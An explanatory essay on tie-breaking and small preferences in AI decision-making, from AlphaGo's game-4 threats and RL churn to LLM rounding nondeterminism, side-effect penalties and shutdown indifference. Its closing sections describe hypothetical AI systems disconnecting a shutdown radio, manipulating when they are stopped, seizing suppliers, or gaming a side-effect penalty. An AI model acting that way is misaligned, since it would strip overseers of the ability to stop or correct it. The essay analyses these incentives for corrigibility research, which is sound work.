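AlphaGo had a strong lead in its fourth game against Lee when Lee played move 78, which one professional called "God's Move". WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The figure "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo then played a series of bad moves. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, singles out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily answer. Such moves lose points or, at best, use up opportunities. AlphaGo later recovered somewhat but resigned.

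Commentators hesitated to call these moves mistakes. Irpan reports that a journalist at the press conference asked what would happen if a medical system made a recommendation that looked wrong and experts assumed they were missing something. Hassabis answered that AlphaGo was a prototype playing a game, and that healthcare would require stringent testing.

A faulty value estimate explains how the trouble began. A program that estimates its chances at 70% when they are much worse will not search hard for a way to recover. But the estimate had fallen by move 87, so this error alone can't explain a pointless threat more than seventy moves later.

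Saturation could explain the later moves. If every move almost certainly loses, the moves' values nearly tie and the choice between them becomes arbitrary. But arbitrary choices should produce a mixture of moves, including many quiet ones, and the moves Kierulf lists are all of one type. It is also doubtful that the position was hopeless at move 87. *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, a post to a mathematics mailing list, gives a guess that Lee's lead was only two to five points.

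Kierulf explains the threats by the way the search averages results. It finds the correct answer to a threat, but its average also includes continuations in which the opponent plays elsewhere. Suppose AlphaGo has a 20% chance of winning after a quiet move. After a threat, it has a 15% chance if Lee answers and a 90% chance if he doesn't. If a tenth of the simulations leave the threat unanswered, its average is 22.5% and the search ranks it above the quiet move. This happens whenever the unanswered share exceeds about 7%. Kierulf would have the program score the threat by the opponent's best reply, which gives its true value of 15%. The rollouts may have made the bias worse, since their fast policy matched experts' moves only 24% of the time. A threat can also delay a bad outcome beyond the depth of a search, which programmers call the horizon effect, but Kierulf's explanation works even when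 the search has found the refutation.

Irpan is more charitable, pointing out that a losing player needs the opponent to make a mistake, so gambling can be reasonable. When he tested a similar search on tic-tac-toe, it faced an opponent with two ways to complete a line. It blocked neither and started a line of its own, because its best chance was to get another turn. AlphaGo did not model Lee as a player who would never miss an obvious reply. Still, its gambles were poor. The mailing-list post notes that Lee had used up his main time and had to play each move within a minute. A top human player would have set him difficult problems instead of making threats with easy answers, as AlphaGo did.

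The evidence therefore suggests that a faulty estimate led to move 79 and that the averaging Kierulf describes led to the threats. Near-ties probably contributed, because a small bias is enough to decide between moves whose values hardly differ. If AlphaGo's search statistics for moves 87 and 161 showed clearly higher values for the threats, that would support Kierulf's explanation, while roughly equal values would suggest a tie. The won endgames are a clearer case of a tie, because changing only the objective recovered the points.

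In lost positions, Kierulf's Go program, SmartGo, adjusts komi internally until it has a good chance of winning, then plays what look like winning moves and waits for a mistake. He doubted this would work for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned who was ahead but not by how much. SAI's network had learned both, and Morandin and colleagues tried a similar approach in games that began with two black stones on the board and a komi of 6.5. Playing White against the weak network, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games in ordinary play. With λ = 0.5, which made their position look better than it was, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network didn't improve, and none of the three gained anything further from λ = 1. Saturation probably hurts a losing player, but these results would also fit Kierulf's explanation, since he proposed adjusting komi as a cure for wishful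 threats.

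## What settles the choice: list order, noise and the history of learning

A small bias in AlphaGo's search was enough to decide between moves of nearly equal value. Designers sometimes pick such a tie-breaker on purpose, but often it is a by-product of how they wrote, trained or ran the program.

### The first option, or a random one

A common routine for finding the highest value goes through the options in order and replaces the best one so far only when it finds a higher-scoring one, so it picks the first of the tied options. If the programmer tests for "at least as high" instead of "higher", it picks the last.

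Some researchers break ties at random instead. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, gave all the top-scoring actions an equal chance. They studied Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after each reward. They started every estimate at 0, so all the actions tied at first.

That first tie can determine every later choice. Suppose two actions both give a reward of 1, both estimates start at 0, and the learner always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it starts with the first action on the list, that action's estimate rises above 0 while the other stays at 0, so the learner never tries the second action. If it chooses at random instead, it keeps repeating whichever action it took first. Lee and Lee's learners avoided this because they also took some random actions throughout training.

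Random tie-breaking can do harm when a system has several objectives. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) showed this with a small decision problem in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Each outcome has, in effect, one benefit and two penalties, and its score is twice the benefit minus the product of the penalties. The agent first goes to state B or state C, then picks one of two options there.

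| State | Option | Benefit | Costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 7 | 1 and 5 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5 and 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 3 and 3 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 5 and 5 | −25 |

The best policy is to go to B and take either option. But the agent learns a separate average for the benefit and for each cost, and then scores those averages. If it chooses at random in B, the benefit averages 7 and the costs average 3 and 3, which gives a score of 14 − 9 = 5, although no visit to B scores 5. C scores 7, so the agent goes there and gets two points less than it would in B. B still looks better than C only if one of B's two options makes up more than about 85% of the average.

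Vamplew and colleagues compared random tie-breaking with two fixed orders, over many combinations of learning rate and exploration. An agent that favoured the lower-numbered option ended up with the suboptimal policy in 1,493 fewer trials than the random agent, or almost 30% of all trials. For an agent that favoured the higher-numbered option, the reduction was 1,385 trials. The lower-numbered order had a small unfair advantage because going to B was option 1. The higher-numbered order had the opposite bias and did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from consistency. The order still determined which of the two optimal policies the agent preferred.

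Random tie-breaking doesn't cause this problem with a single reward, because tied actions have the same average reward. It is also safe when the score is a weighted sum of the objectives. In the experiment, breaking ties in a fixed order only partly solved the problem, because the preferred option in B can switch back and forth while the estimates are still settling, which mixes the outcomes much as random tie-breaking does. Reducing the benefit of option 2 in B by 0.0001 nearly eliminated the failures, even with random tie-breaking, because it left option 1 as the only best choice.

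### Estimation error

A rule for breaking exact ties seldom applies to learned values, because two estimates are rarely exactly equal. The program picks the option with the higher estimate, and when two estimates are close, estimation error may determine which is higher.

Suppose the true values of two actions differ by 0.01, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The worse action looks better whenever error shifts this difference by more than 0.01 in its favour, which happens about 24% of the time. Reducing this to 2.5% would take about eight times as much data, because the standard deviation of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If the true values are equal, each action looks better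 half the time, however much data there is. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out in the difference.

The resulting choices may look erratic or consistent. A program that runs new simulations before every move can choose differently each time it reaches the same position. A trained network whose parameters no longer change makes the same error each time, so it makes the same choice.

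Error also makes a group of tied options look better than it is, because the program judges the group by its highest estimate. Lee and Lee used a standard test problem in which going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards all average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. These actions tie, and all are worse than going right. But if the learner tries eight of them once each, the highest reward will be about 1.3 on average, so going left looks better. With a hundred actions, the figure is about 2.4. Ordinary Q-learning therefore tends to go left too often until it has enough experience to correct the estimates.

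### Preferred actions that change with every update

Value estimates keep changing during training, and the preferred action changes with them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens in agents that learn Atari video games with a neural network. The researchers compared each network with a copy from one update earlier and counted the situations in which the highest-valued action had changed. On average, it changed in about 9% of situations per update for one type of agent and 6% for another. The researchers had also asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, and the median answer was 1,000, compared with a measured figure of about one.

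Each update uses only a small batch of past experience, 32 steps for one of the two agents, but it changes parameters that the network uses in every situation. It therefore shifts all the estimates slightly and can reverse the order of two actions whose estimates are close. If each update changes the preferred action in 10% of situations, ten million updates change it about a million times per situation. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations, even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal.

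Small action gaps contribute to churn. When Schaul and colleagues used a learning method that widens these gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions, churn fell substantially. But exact ties explain little of the churn in Atari. In some games several controls do the same thing, yet most switches were not between equivalent actions. Even when the researchers gave the agent three copies of every action, it did not switch mainly between copies. They concluded that the main cause of churn was noisy updates to a network in which every update affects every situation. Consistent with this, churn dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model.

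They found a clearer effect of ties in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. While the ball is still high, the paddle has time to go the wrong way and come back, so several moves tie. As the ball nears the bottom, only one move may work. Well after the agents had learned to play perfectly, most of the remaining changes in their choice of move occurred where the action gap was zero. Some ties mattered only late in training. When the paddle is against a wall, standing still and pushing into the wall have the same effect, but the agents rarely switched between them at first. The researchers attribute this to the agents not yet having learned that the two moves were equally good.

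In another test in Catch, researchers trained networks to imitate an optimal player. When this player broke ties at random, the networks kept changing their choices even after they had learned to play perfectly. When it always broke ties the same way, their choices changed little.

Churn can help during training because it leads an agent to try different actions. In many of the Atari games, agents learned well without deliberate random actions, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour.

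Later work found more harm than benefit from churn. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found it in three other widely used methods, PPO, TD3 and SAC, which learn a policy directly as well as estimating values. They argue that changes in the values and changes in the policy distort each other, and that these errors build up. Penalising a network for changing its outputs in situations outside the current batch improved learning in most of their tasks. For a PPO network four times the usual width, it raised the average score on a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn gets worse as agents lose the ability to learn new tasks, and that reducing it helps them keep learning.

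These results are compatible with the Atari findings. Schaul and colleagues found that agents kept most of churn's benefit for exploration even when they acted on a copy of the network refreshed only about every 1,000 updates. Ordinary training therefore produces far more churn than exploration needs, and reducing it need not do harm.

When training stops also affects which of several equally good options a finished system chooses. Two copies of an agent saved one update apart can score the same but prefer different actions in one out of twenty situations.

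### Rounding error in language models

Rounding can change a model's choice even after training has finished. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. In greedy decoding, also called "temperature 0", the program always takes the most probable one. The same prompt often still produces different text from one run to the next, although many developers expect identical output.

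Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Between 1 and 2, the numbers BF16 can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027.

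The order of addition can depend on what other users are doing. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes several requests together in a batch. Batches are larger at busy times, and the chip's software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The company repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, which counts against many engineers' explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. In another test, summarised in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a large model and got 80 different texts, all of which were the same for the first 102 tokens.

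Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities at the point where the texts from two runs of a model first differ. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the program chose "have". Rounding error changed the probability of "know" by about three percentage points, which shows that it can change the choice even when two options don't look tied.

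Researchers tested four models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly disappeared. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites a comparison in which changing only the software that runs a model shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

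The margin between the top two tokens' scores is a good guide to where texts diverge. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats. The chosen token changed mainly where the margin was small enough for rounding error to reverse the order of the top two scores. The amount of error that built up over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish these steps from the others. On one type of chip, recalculating only the final layer at 32-bit precision when the margin was small raised the share of texts that matched exactly by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the running time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same mechanism for changes in batch size, where differences in the last digit can reverse the order of two close scores.

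Developers can also fix the order of addition so that the same request produces the same text, though this slows the software down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its software, compared with the 61.5% Thinking Machines had reported. The choice between two tied tokens becomes repeatable but is still arbitrary.

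Two tokens can also be tied in probability without being tied in the objective. The probabilities are the model's predictions of how the text will continue, whereas the test scores whether the answer is correct. Since rounding changed the accuracy in these experiments, some tokens with nearly equal probabilities must have led to answers that scored differently.

### How early luck becomes a preference

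Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, the learner takes an action and makes it more likely in proportion to the reward. If two actions are tied, the learner can develop a strong preference for one just because it happened to take that action more often early in training.

Suppose actions A and B both pay 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and takes A with probability

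p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The learner starts at θ = 0, where it is equally likely to choose A or B. After each action, it changes θ by the step size times the reward times the slope of the logarithm of that action's probability. If p is the probability of A, this slope is 1 − p for A and −p for B. With a step size and reward of 1, the first update moves θ to 0.5 if the learner took A, which raises p to 62%, and to −0.5 if it took B, which lowers p to 38%. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected change in θ is zero.

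Suppose the learner took A first. At 62/38 it will probably take A again, which moves the policy to 71/29. If it takes B instead, the policy moves to 47/53. The less likely action causes the larger change, and the two effects balance exactly:

p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 0.

The objective therefore does not change θ on average, but θ still moves at random. The variance of each step is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50/50 and close to zero when one action dominates. Random steps soon move the policy away from 50/50, and it then tends to stay near one end because it rarely tries the other action. The policy takes a few dozen steps on average to reach 90/10 or 10/90. It can still come back, but slowly. At 99/1 the learner tries the less likely action about once in 100 steps, and one such try only brings the policy back to about 97/3.

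If a researcher repeated this training many times with different random numbers, about half the runs would favour A and half B. Each result would look like something the system had learned about the task. The size of the reward also matters. If both actions earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, the first step alone would take the policy to about 99/1, although neither action would be better than the other.

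The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, typically the average reward, before each update. If A pays r_A and B pays r_B, the expected change in θ with a step size of 1 is

p(1 − p)(r_A − b) − (1 − p)p(r_B − b) = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

The baseline cancels out on average, so it changes only the random part of each step. When both actions give a reward of exactly 1 and the baseline is 1, the difference is zero and θ does not move. Some training methods for language models use the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline, so the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards.

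Subtracting the average reward fully stops the drift only if the individual rewards are equal, and even then it leaves a policy that has already drifted to 90/10 where it is. Suppose each action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, but after the subtraction the learner receives −1 or 1, so θ moves as far at each step as it did without a baseline when both actions always gave 1. The probabilities of two equally good actions can therefore still drift apart in a task with noisy outcomes.

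### Entropy bonuses and reference models

Designers often add a term to the objective that discourages extreme policies, which is called regularisation. They may do this to encourage exploration or to keep a model from changing too much, but the term also affects how the system chooses between tied options.

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. Let πᵢ be the probability of action i and qᵢ its value. The policy then maximises

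Σ πᵢqᵢ − τ Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ,

where τ sets the strength of the bonus. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to πᵢ, which is qᵢ − τ(ln πᵢ + 1), must therefore be the same for every action. Solving for πᵢ gives

πᵢ = e^(qᵢ/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two actions with equal values have equal probabilities, whatever the strength of the bonus.

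The bonus also gives some probability to worse actions. The van's three routes have values of 1, 1 and 0.8. With τ = 0.1, the program takes the main road and the ring road 47% of the time each and the ferry 6% of the time. With τ = 0.02, it almost never takes the ferry. The strength of the bonus also affects near-ties. If two actions' values differ by 0.01, the program picks the better one about 52% of the time when τ = 0.1 and nearly always when τ = 0.001.

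When a system chooses evenly among tied actions, how the programmer divides up the options can affect how often each outcome occurs. If the programmer lists the ring road twice under different names, it makes up two of the three tied entries, and the van takes it about two thirds of the time.

Random variation during training may also outweigh a weak bonus. In the example with actions A and B, a bonus with τ = 0.01 pulls a 90/10 policy back towards 50/50 by an average of only 0.002 in θ per step. Without a baseline, a single reward moves θ by 0.1 or 0.9. The bonus works as intended only if the steps are small enough, or the noise low enough, for its pull to add up.

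Developers of language models more often use a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model from which the new round of training starts. If ρᵢ is the probability that the reference model gives to option i, the policy maximises

Σ πᵢqᵢ − β Σ πᵢ ln(πᵢ/ρᵢ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The same argument as before requires qᵢ − β(ln(πᵢ/ρᵢ) + 1) to be equal for all options, which gives

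πᵢ = ρᵢe^(qᵢ/β) / Z.

When two options have the same value, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. So π₁/π₂ = ρ₁/ρ₂, and if the reference model splits its choices between them 90/10, the new policy does too. If the reference model gives every option the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus.

Tied options keep the same ratio of probabilities even when training nearly rules out a third option. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 45%, 5% and 50%, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. With β = 0.2, the new probabilities are about 89%, 10% and 1%. The first answer's probability has nearly doubled, but it is still nine times as likely as the second. Both have the same reward, so the first answer's advantage over the second comes entirely from the reference model.

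The penalty can also outweigh a real difference in reward. If the reference split is 90/10, the second option becomes more likely than the first only when its reward is higher by more than β ln 9, or about 2.2β. With β = 0.1, a second option that scores 0.1 higher still gets only 23% of the choices.

The way people run the finished model can undo either kind of split. If the program always takes the most probable option, a 90/10 split becomes 100/0. An exact 50/50 split is a tie again, and list order or rounding error settles it.

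## Small preferences that decide everything, by design or by accident

List order and rounding error can settle a tie because the objective doesn't favour any of the tied options. Any term added to the objective will also settle the tie if it scores those options differently, however small the difference.

Suppose the van's ferry now runs late only one day in twenty. The main road and the ring road still have a value of 1.00, and the ferry has 0.95. If the company adds a bonus of 0.01 for the main road, the program takes the main road every day without losing any punctuality. A bonus of 0.06 for the ferry would raise its value to 1.01, so the program would take the ferry every day and deliver late one day in twenty. To be safe, a bonus has to be smaller than the action gap between the tied options and the best of the rest, which is 0.05 here.

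When the program only has estimates, the bonus also has to be large enough relative to their errors. If the estimates for the two roads have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, a bonus of 0.01 puts the main road ahead of the ring road only about 64% of the time. Raising this to 97.5% takes a bonus of about 0.055. If the company gives that bonus for a general quality, such as avoiding the town centre, the ferry may get it too and score higher than a road that doesn't. The score and delay terms in Go and chess programs also have to be large enough to matter despite estimation errors, but small enough not to outweigh real differences between options.

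### A bonus that makes one policy uniquely best

Economists study a similar problem between people. A principal depends on the choices of an agent who has different goals. The principal can pay the agent to choose differently. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) analyses a principal with a limited budget for these payments. One of its examples is a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for using certain roads.

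In this setting, the way the agent breaks ties can decide whether the principal gets any reward. Suppose going right gives the agent 1 and the principal 0, while going left gives the agent 0 and the principal 1. If the principal offers a bonus of 0.99 for going left, the agent still goes right. A bonus of 1 makes the two actions tie, and the principal then gets 1 or 0 depending on how the agent breaks the tie. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, but they prove that a principal who can't rely on this needs to offer only a slightly larger bonus.

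The proof adds a tiny bonus to the intended action in every situation. The bonus is δ at the last decision, 2δ at the one before, then 4δ, 8δ and so on. An agent that departs from the intended policy with four decisions left gives up 8δ and can collect at most 4δ + 2δ + δ = 7δ from the later bonuses. The original rewards cannot make up the difference, because the intended policy was already one of the optimal policies, so it becomes the only optimal one. Equal bonuses would not guarantee this, because a detour with more decisions could collect more of them.

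This argument assumes that the environment has no cycles, so the agent can never return to an earlier situation. With cycles, the agent might loop and collect the same bonus repeatedly. If a task has a fixed number of steps, designers can remove the cycles by treating the same place at two different times as two situations.

The result is hard to use in practice because the last bonuses are so small. If the bonuses along a path of twenty decisions add up to 0.01, the final one is about a hundred-millionth. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding that to 1 gives exactly 1, so the options tie again. The principal also has to know the intended action in every situation, but designers often train a system because they don't know what it should do.

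### Ranked objectives

Designers can avoid choosing the size of a bonus by ranking their objectives. The second objective then counts only among options that tie on the first. This is called lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries also use the second letter to order words only when the first letters match. If the van's company ranks punctuality first and fuel second, the program compares fuel only for the main road and the ring road, so the ferry can't win however little fuel it uses.

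*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn separate action values for each objective. One of them keeps the actions that score best on the first objective, narrows these to the ones that score best on the second, and so on, then chooses at random among those that remain.

Learned values seldom tie exactly, so a strict ranking rarely uses its lower-priority criteria. If the program estimates a 97.01% chance of arriving on time by the ring road and 97.00% by the main road, it takes the ring road and never compares the fuel. The company pays for twice the fuel because of a difference of one in ten thousand, which may be noise.

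Skalse and colleagues therefore treat two actions as tied if their values differ by less than a tolerance τ. A tolerance of 0.01 would keep both roads in the comparison. A tolerance of 0.06 would also include the ferry, and the program would take it if it used the least fuel, which is the same mistake as with the bonus of 0.06.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds the right policy if the tolerance τ is above zero but below the smallest difference between any two actions' values, for every objective and in every situation. They acknowledge that designers generally can't work out this difference in advance. Taken literally, the condition also excludes every problem with an exact tie, because the smallest difference is then zero and τ can't be both above and below zero. For other tolerances, they prove a weaker guarantee that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most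 τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, which is the whole reward for a delivery. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a tolerance of 0.0001, and estimation error can easily be larger than that.

Designers can also create ties deliberately. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes objectives with thresholds beyond which further improvement doesn't count. Someone who needs to arrive within 30 minutes can treat 20 and 25 minutes as equal and choose the cheaper route. A related method sets the limit relative to the best available option, for example by accepting any route at most 20% slower than the fastest.

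Thresholds make the second objective count more often, but the usual learning methods lose their guarantees. Whether a van can still meet a 30-minute limit depends on how long it has already been driving, but an ordinary action value is based only on the van's present situation. Tercan and Prabhu found that existing methods can fail when the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route taken, as in the van's case. Their method adjusts the policy directly, using changes that improve one objective without making the more important ones worse.

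Some rewards described as lexicographic do not follow the ranking. *EvoIdeator* (2026) gives one for training a language model to propose scientific ideas. Its checklist has five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other idea earns a point for every criterion it meets, primary or secondary. By this formula, an idea that meets all five primary criteria scores 5, but one that meets only three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7. The secondary criteria also make no difference among ideas that meet all five primary ones, although a ranked objective would use them to choose between those ideas.

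### Why neglected variables go to extremes

Small terms also get into an objective by accident. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the result in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge.org. He argued that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

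Suppose the van's program can also choose a speed between 50 and 120 km/h, and the van's chance of arriving by noon rises evenly from 99.90% at the lowest speed to 99.97% at the highest. The objective doesn't mention speed, and driving at 120 instead of 50 adds only 0.07 percentage points. Still, a program that calculates these chances exactly will always choose 120. It would do the same if the benefit were a thousand times smaller, because it picks the speed with the highest chance, however small the difference.

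A program that was truly indifferent to speed would behave differently. If speed had no effect on the chance of arriving by noon, all speeds would tie, and the program would choose by list order or at random. It might still drive at 120 sometimes, but its objective wouldn't favour that speed. People may say in both cases that the program doesn't care about speed, but that is accurate only when the speeds tie.

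The program would not necessarily choose an extreme speed. If driving faster than 90 caused accidents and therefore late deliveries, it would settle near 90. A program that learns from experience may also fail to detect a very small benefit. To distinguish 99.90% from 99.97% reliably, it would need about 10,000 trips at each speed. A less capable system might therefore choose its speed arbitrarily, while a more capable one would find the benefit and always drive as fast as possible.

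Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world that all use up a shared resource, but the system's objective includes only some of them. They show that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the system could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective.

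One example of the model is a service that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose each level starts at 5 and can't fall below 0. The four levels then total 20, the highest total possible. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to 0. The total of the two measured levels rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total of all four falls from 20 to 14.1. Giving up the last 0.1 of well-being raises the measured total by only 0.0007, but the system still does it.

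This proof depends on the shared resource. If an omitted attribute used none of it, lowering that attribute would gain nothing, so its levels would tie and the theorem would not apply. Whether reaching the lowest level does serious harm depends on how low the attribute can go and on whether gains elsewhere can make up for the loss.

Modest targets do not necessarily prevent extremes. The blog post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a system whose target is to make exactly 15 widgets, with a penalty equal to the square of any error. If v is the number it makes, its expected score is

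−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

An ordinary factory can make 15 on average, which reduces the second term to zero. The system can then improve its score only by reducing the variance. If production has a standard deviation of 1, the score is −1. Spare machines might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise the score to −0.01. Taking control of the suppliers might reduce it to 0.01, which would raise the score by less than 0.01. The objective subtracts nothing for the extra machines or the suppliers' loss of independence, so even this small gain is enough to make taking control the higher-scoring option.

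### Penalties for side effects

Designers could add each neglected variable to the objective, but they would have to think of all of them first. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, thinks it is very unlikely that anyone can specify objectives completely and correctly for use in the real world. He would rather build systems that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people.

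A penalty for side effects is meant to cover the omitted variables without listing them. The system receives its ordinary reward minus β times a measure of how much it has changed the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with what it would have been if the AI had never existed, and to attach a large penalty to the difference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find, in their own model, that people can benefit from continuing to update the objective as the system works.

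If two options tie exactly, even a tiny penalty for changing things is enough to select the one that changes less. If the reward favours an extreme, the penalty has to be larger than the reward gained by moving towards it. For example, each extra km/h raises the van's chance of arriving on time by 0.00001. If the program loses 0.00002 for every km/h above or below the usual speed of 80, it will drive at 80. But every delivery also burns fuel and moves a parcel. If the penalty for those changes is more than 1, the reward for arriving on time, the best policy is to leave the van in the garage.

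The comparison can also produce odd behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent did nothing, an intact vase counts as a change. After collecting its reward, the agent can avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

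### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

Some researchers want a system to be indifferent to whether people switch it off. A program that earns rewards by working usually has a reason to prevent this. Suppose the van's program would earn 10 points from a full day of deliveries, and there is a 10% chance that the dispatcher will stop it by radio before it has earned anything. If it leaves the radio on, its expected score is 9 points. If it uses 0.1 points' worth of delivery time to disconnect the radio, its expected score is 9.9, so it disconnects the radio.

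Armstrong (2010), in *Utility Indifference*, proposed removing this incentive by compensating the system for being shut down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed the idea in *Corrigibility*, a paper about designing systems that accept correction. Let N be the expected reward from an action if no stop signal comes, S the expected reward if it does come, and p the probability of the signal. If the system receives an extra N − S when the signal comes, its expected total is

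(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

The probability of shutdown has cancelled out. Leaving the radio on is now worth 10 points and disconnecting it is worth 9.9, so the program leaves it on. The program also gains nothing by provoking the dispatcher into stopping it. Once the signal arrives, the compensation is fixed and the program's remaining choices affect only its reward for shutting down, so it shuts down.

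Under this solution, each action is worth N, so the program plans as if nobody will ever stop it. For example, it will drive onto a narrow bridge without accounting for the fact that a van stopped there would block traffic.

The program can also gain by influencing when the signal comes. Suppose a day is equally likely to be worth 10 points or nothing. If the dispatcher's signals are unrelated to how the day turns out, N is 5. But if the program persuades the dispatcher to stop it on exactly the bad days, every day without a signal is worth 10, so N rises to 10 although the deliveries are no better. Decision theorists call this managing the news. To prevent it, the compensation has to equal what that particular day would have been worth without the signal. The program then gets nothing for a bad day, and the average is 5 again.

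### Missing preferences

Designers can't get the same result by making the system indifferent between any short day and any long one. Suppose it prefers a long day worth 10 points to one worth 9. If it is indifferent between each of these and the same short day, then to be consistent it must also be indifferent between the two long days, which contradicts its preference.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, proposes that the system should lack a preference between the two lengths without being indifferent between them. Indifference ends as soon as either option improves, whereas a lack of preference can survive small improvements. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever comes with an extra cent, but someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided if one of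 them pays an extra euro a year.

Thornley's system has preferences only between histories of the same length. It can prefer a productive long day to an equally long unproductive one, but it has no preference between a long day and a short one. When it lacks a preference, it chooses at random.

Because the system can't be sure when a shutdown will come, Thornley adds a rule for uncertain choices. The system compares two actions separately for each possible shutdown time. If one action is at least as good in every case and better in at least one, the system never chooses the other. Disconnecting the radio loses 0.1 points whether the day is short or long, so the system never does it. It doesn't matter that disconnecting makes a long day more likely.

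A small difference in effort or resources again decides what the system does. If disconnecting the radio took no effort or resources, it would be as good as leaving it on for every length of day, and a system that chose between them at random might disconnect it. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown always takes at least some effort or resources. In Armstrong's scheme, too, disconnecting the radio would tie with leaving it on if it took none.

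A common objection to missing preferences is that they let a system trade its way to a worse result. It might swap a long day worth 10 points for a short day, and then swap the short day for a long day worth 9.9, without preferring to keep what it had at either step. Thornley answers that a system can refuse any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the day worth 10, it won't accept the one worth 9.9. This prevents the loss, but because of its earlier choice, the system now keeps the short day as if it preferred it, when it was supposed to have no preference between the two.

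### Who keeps the shutdown mechanism working

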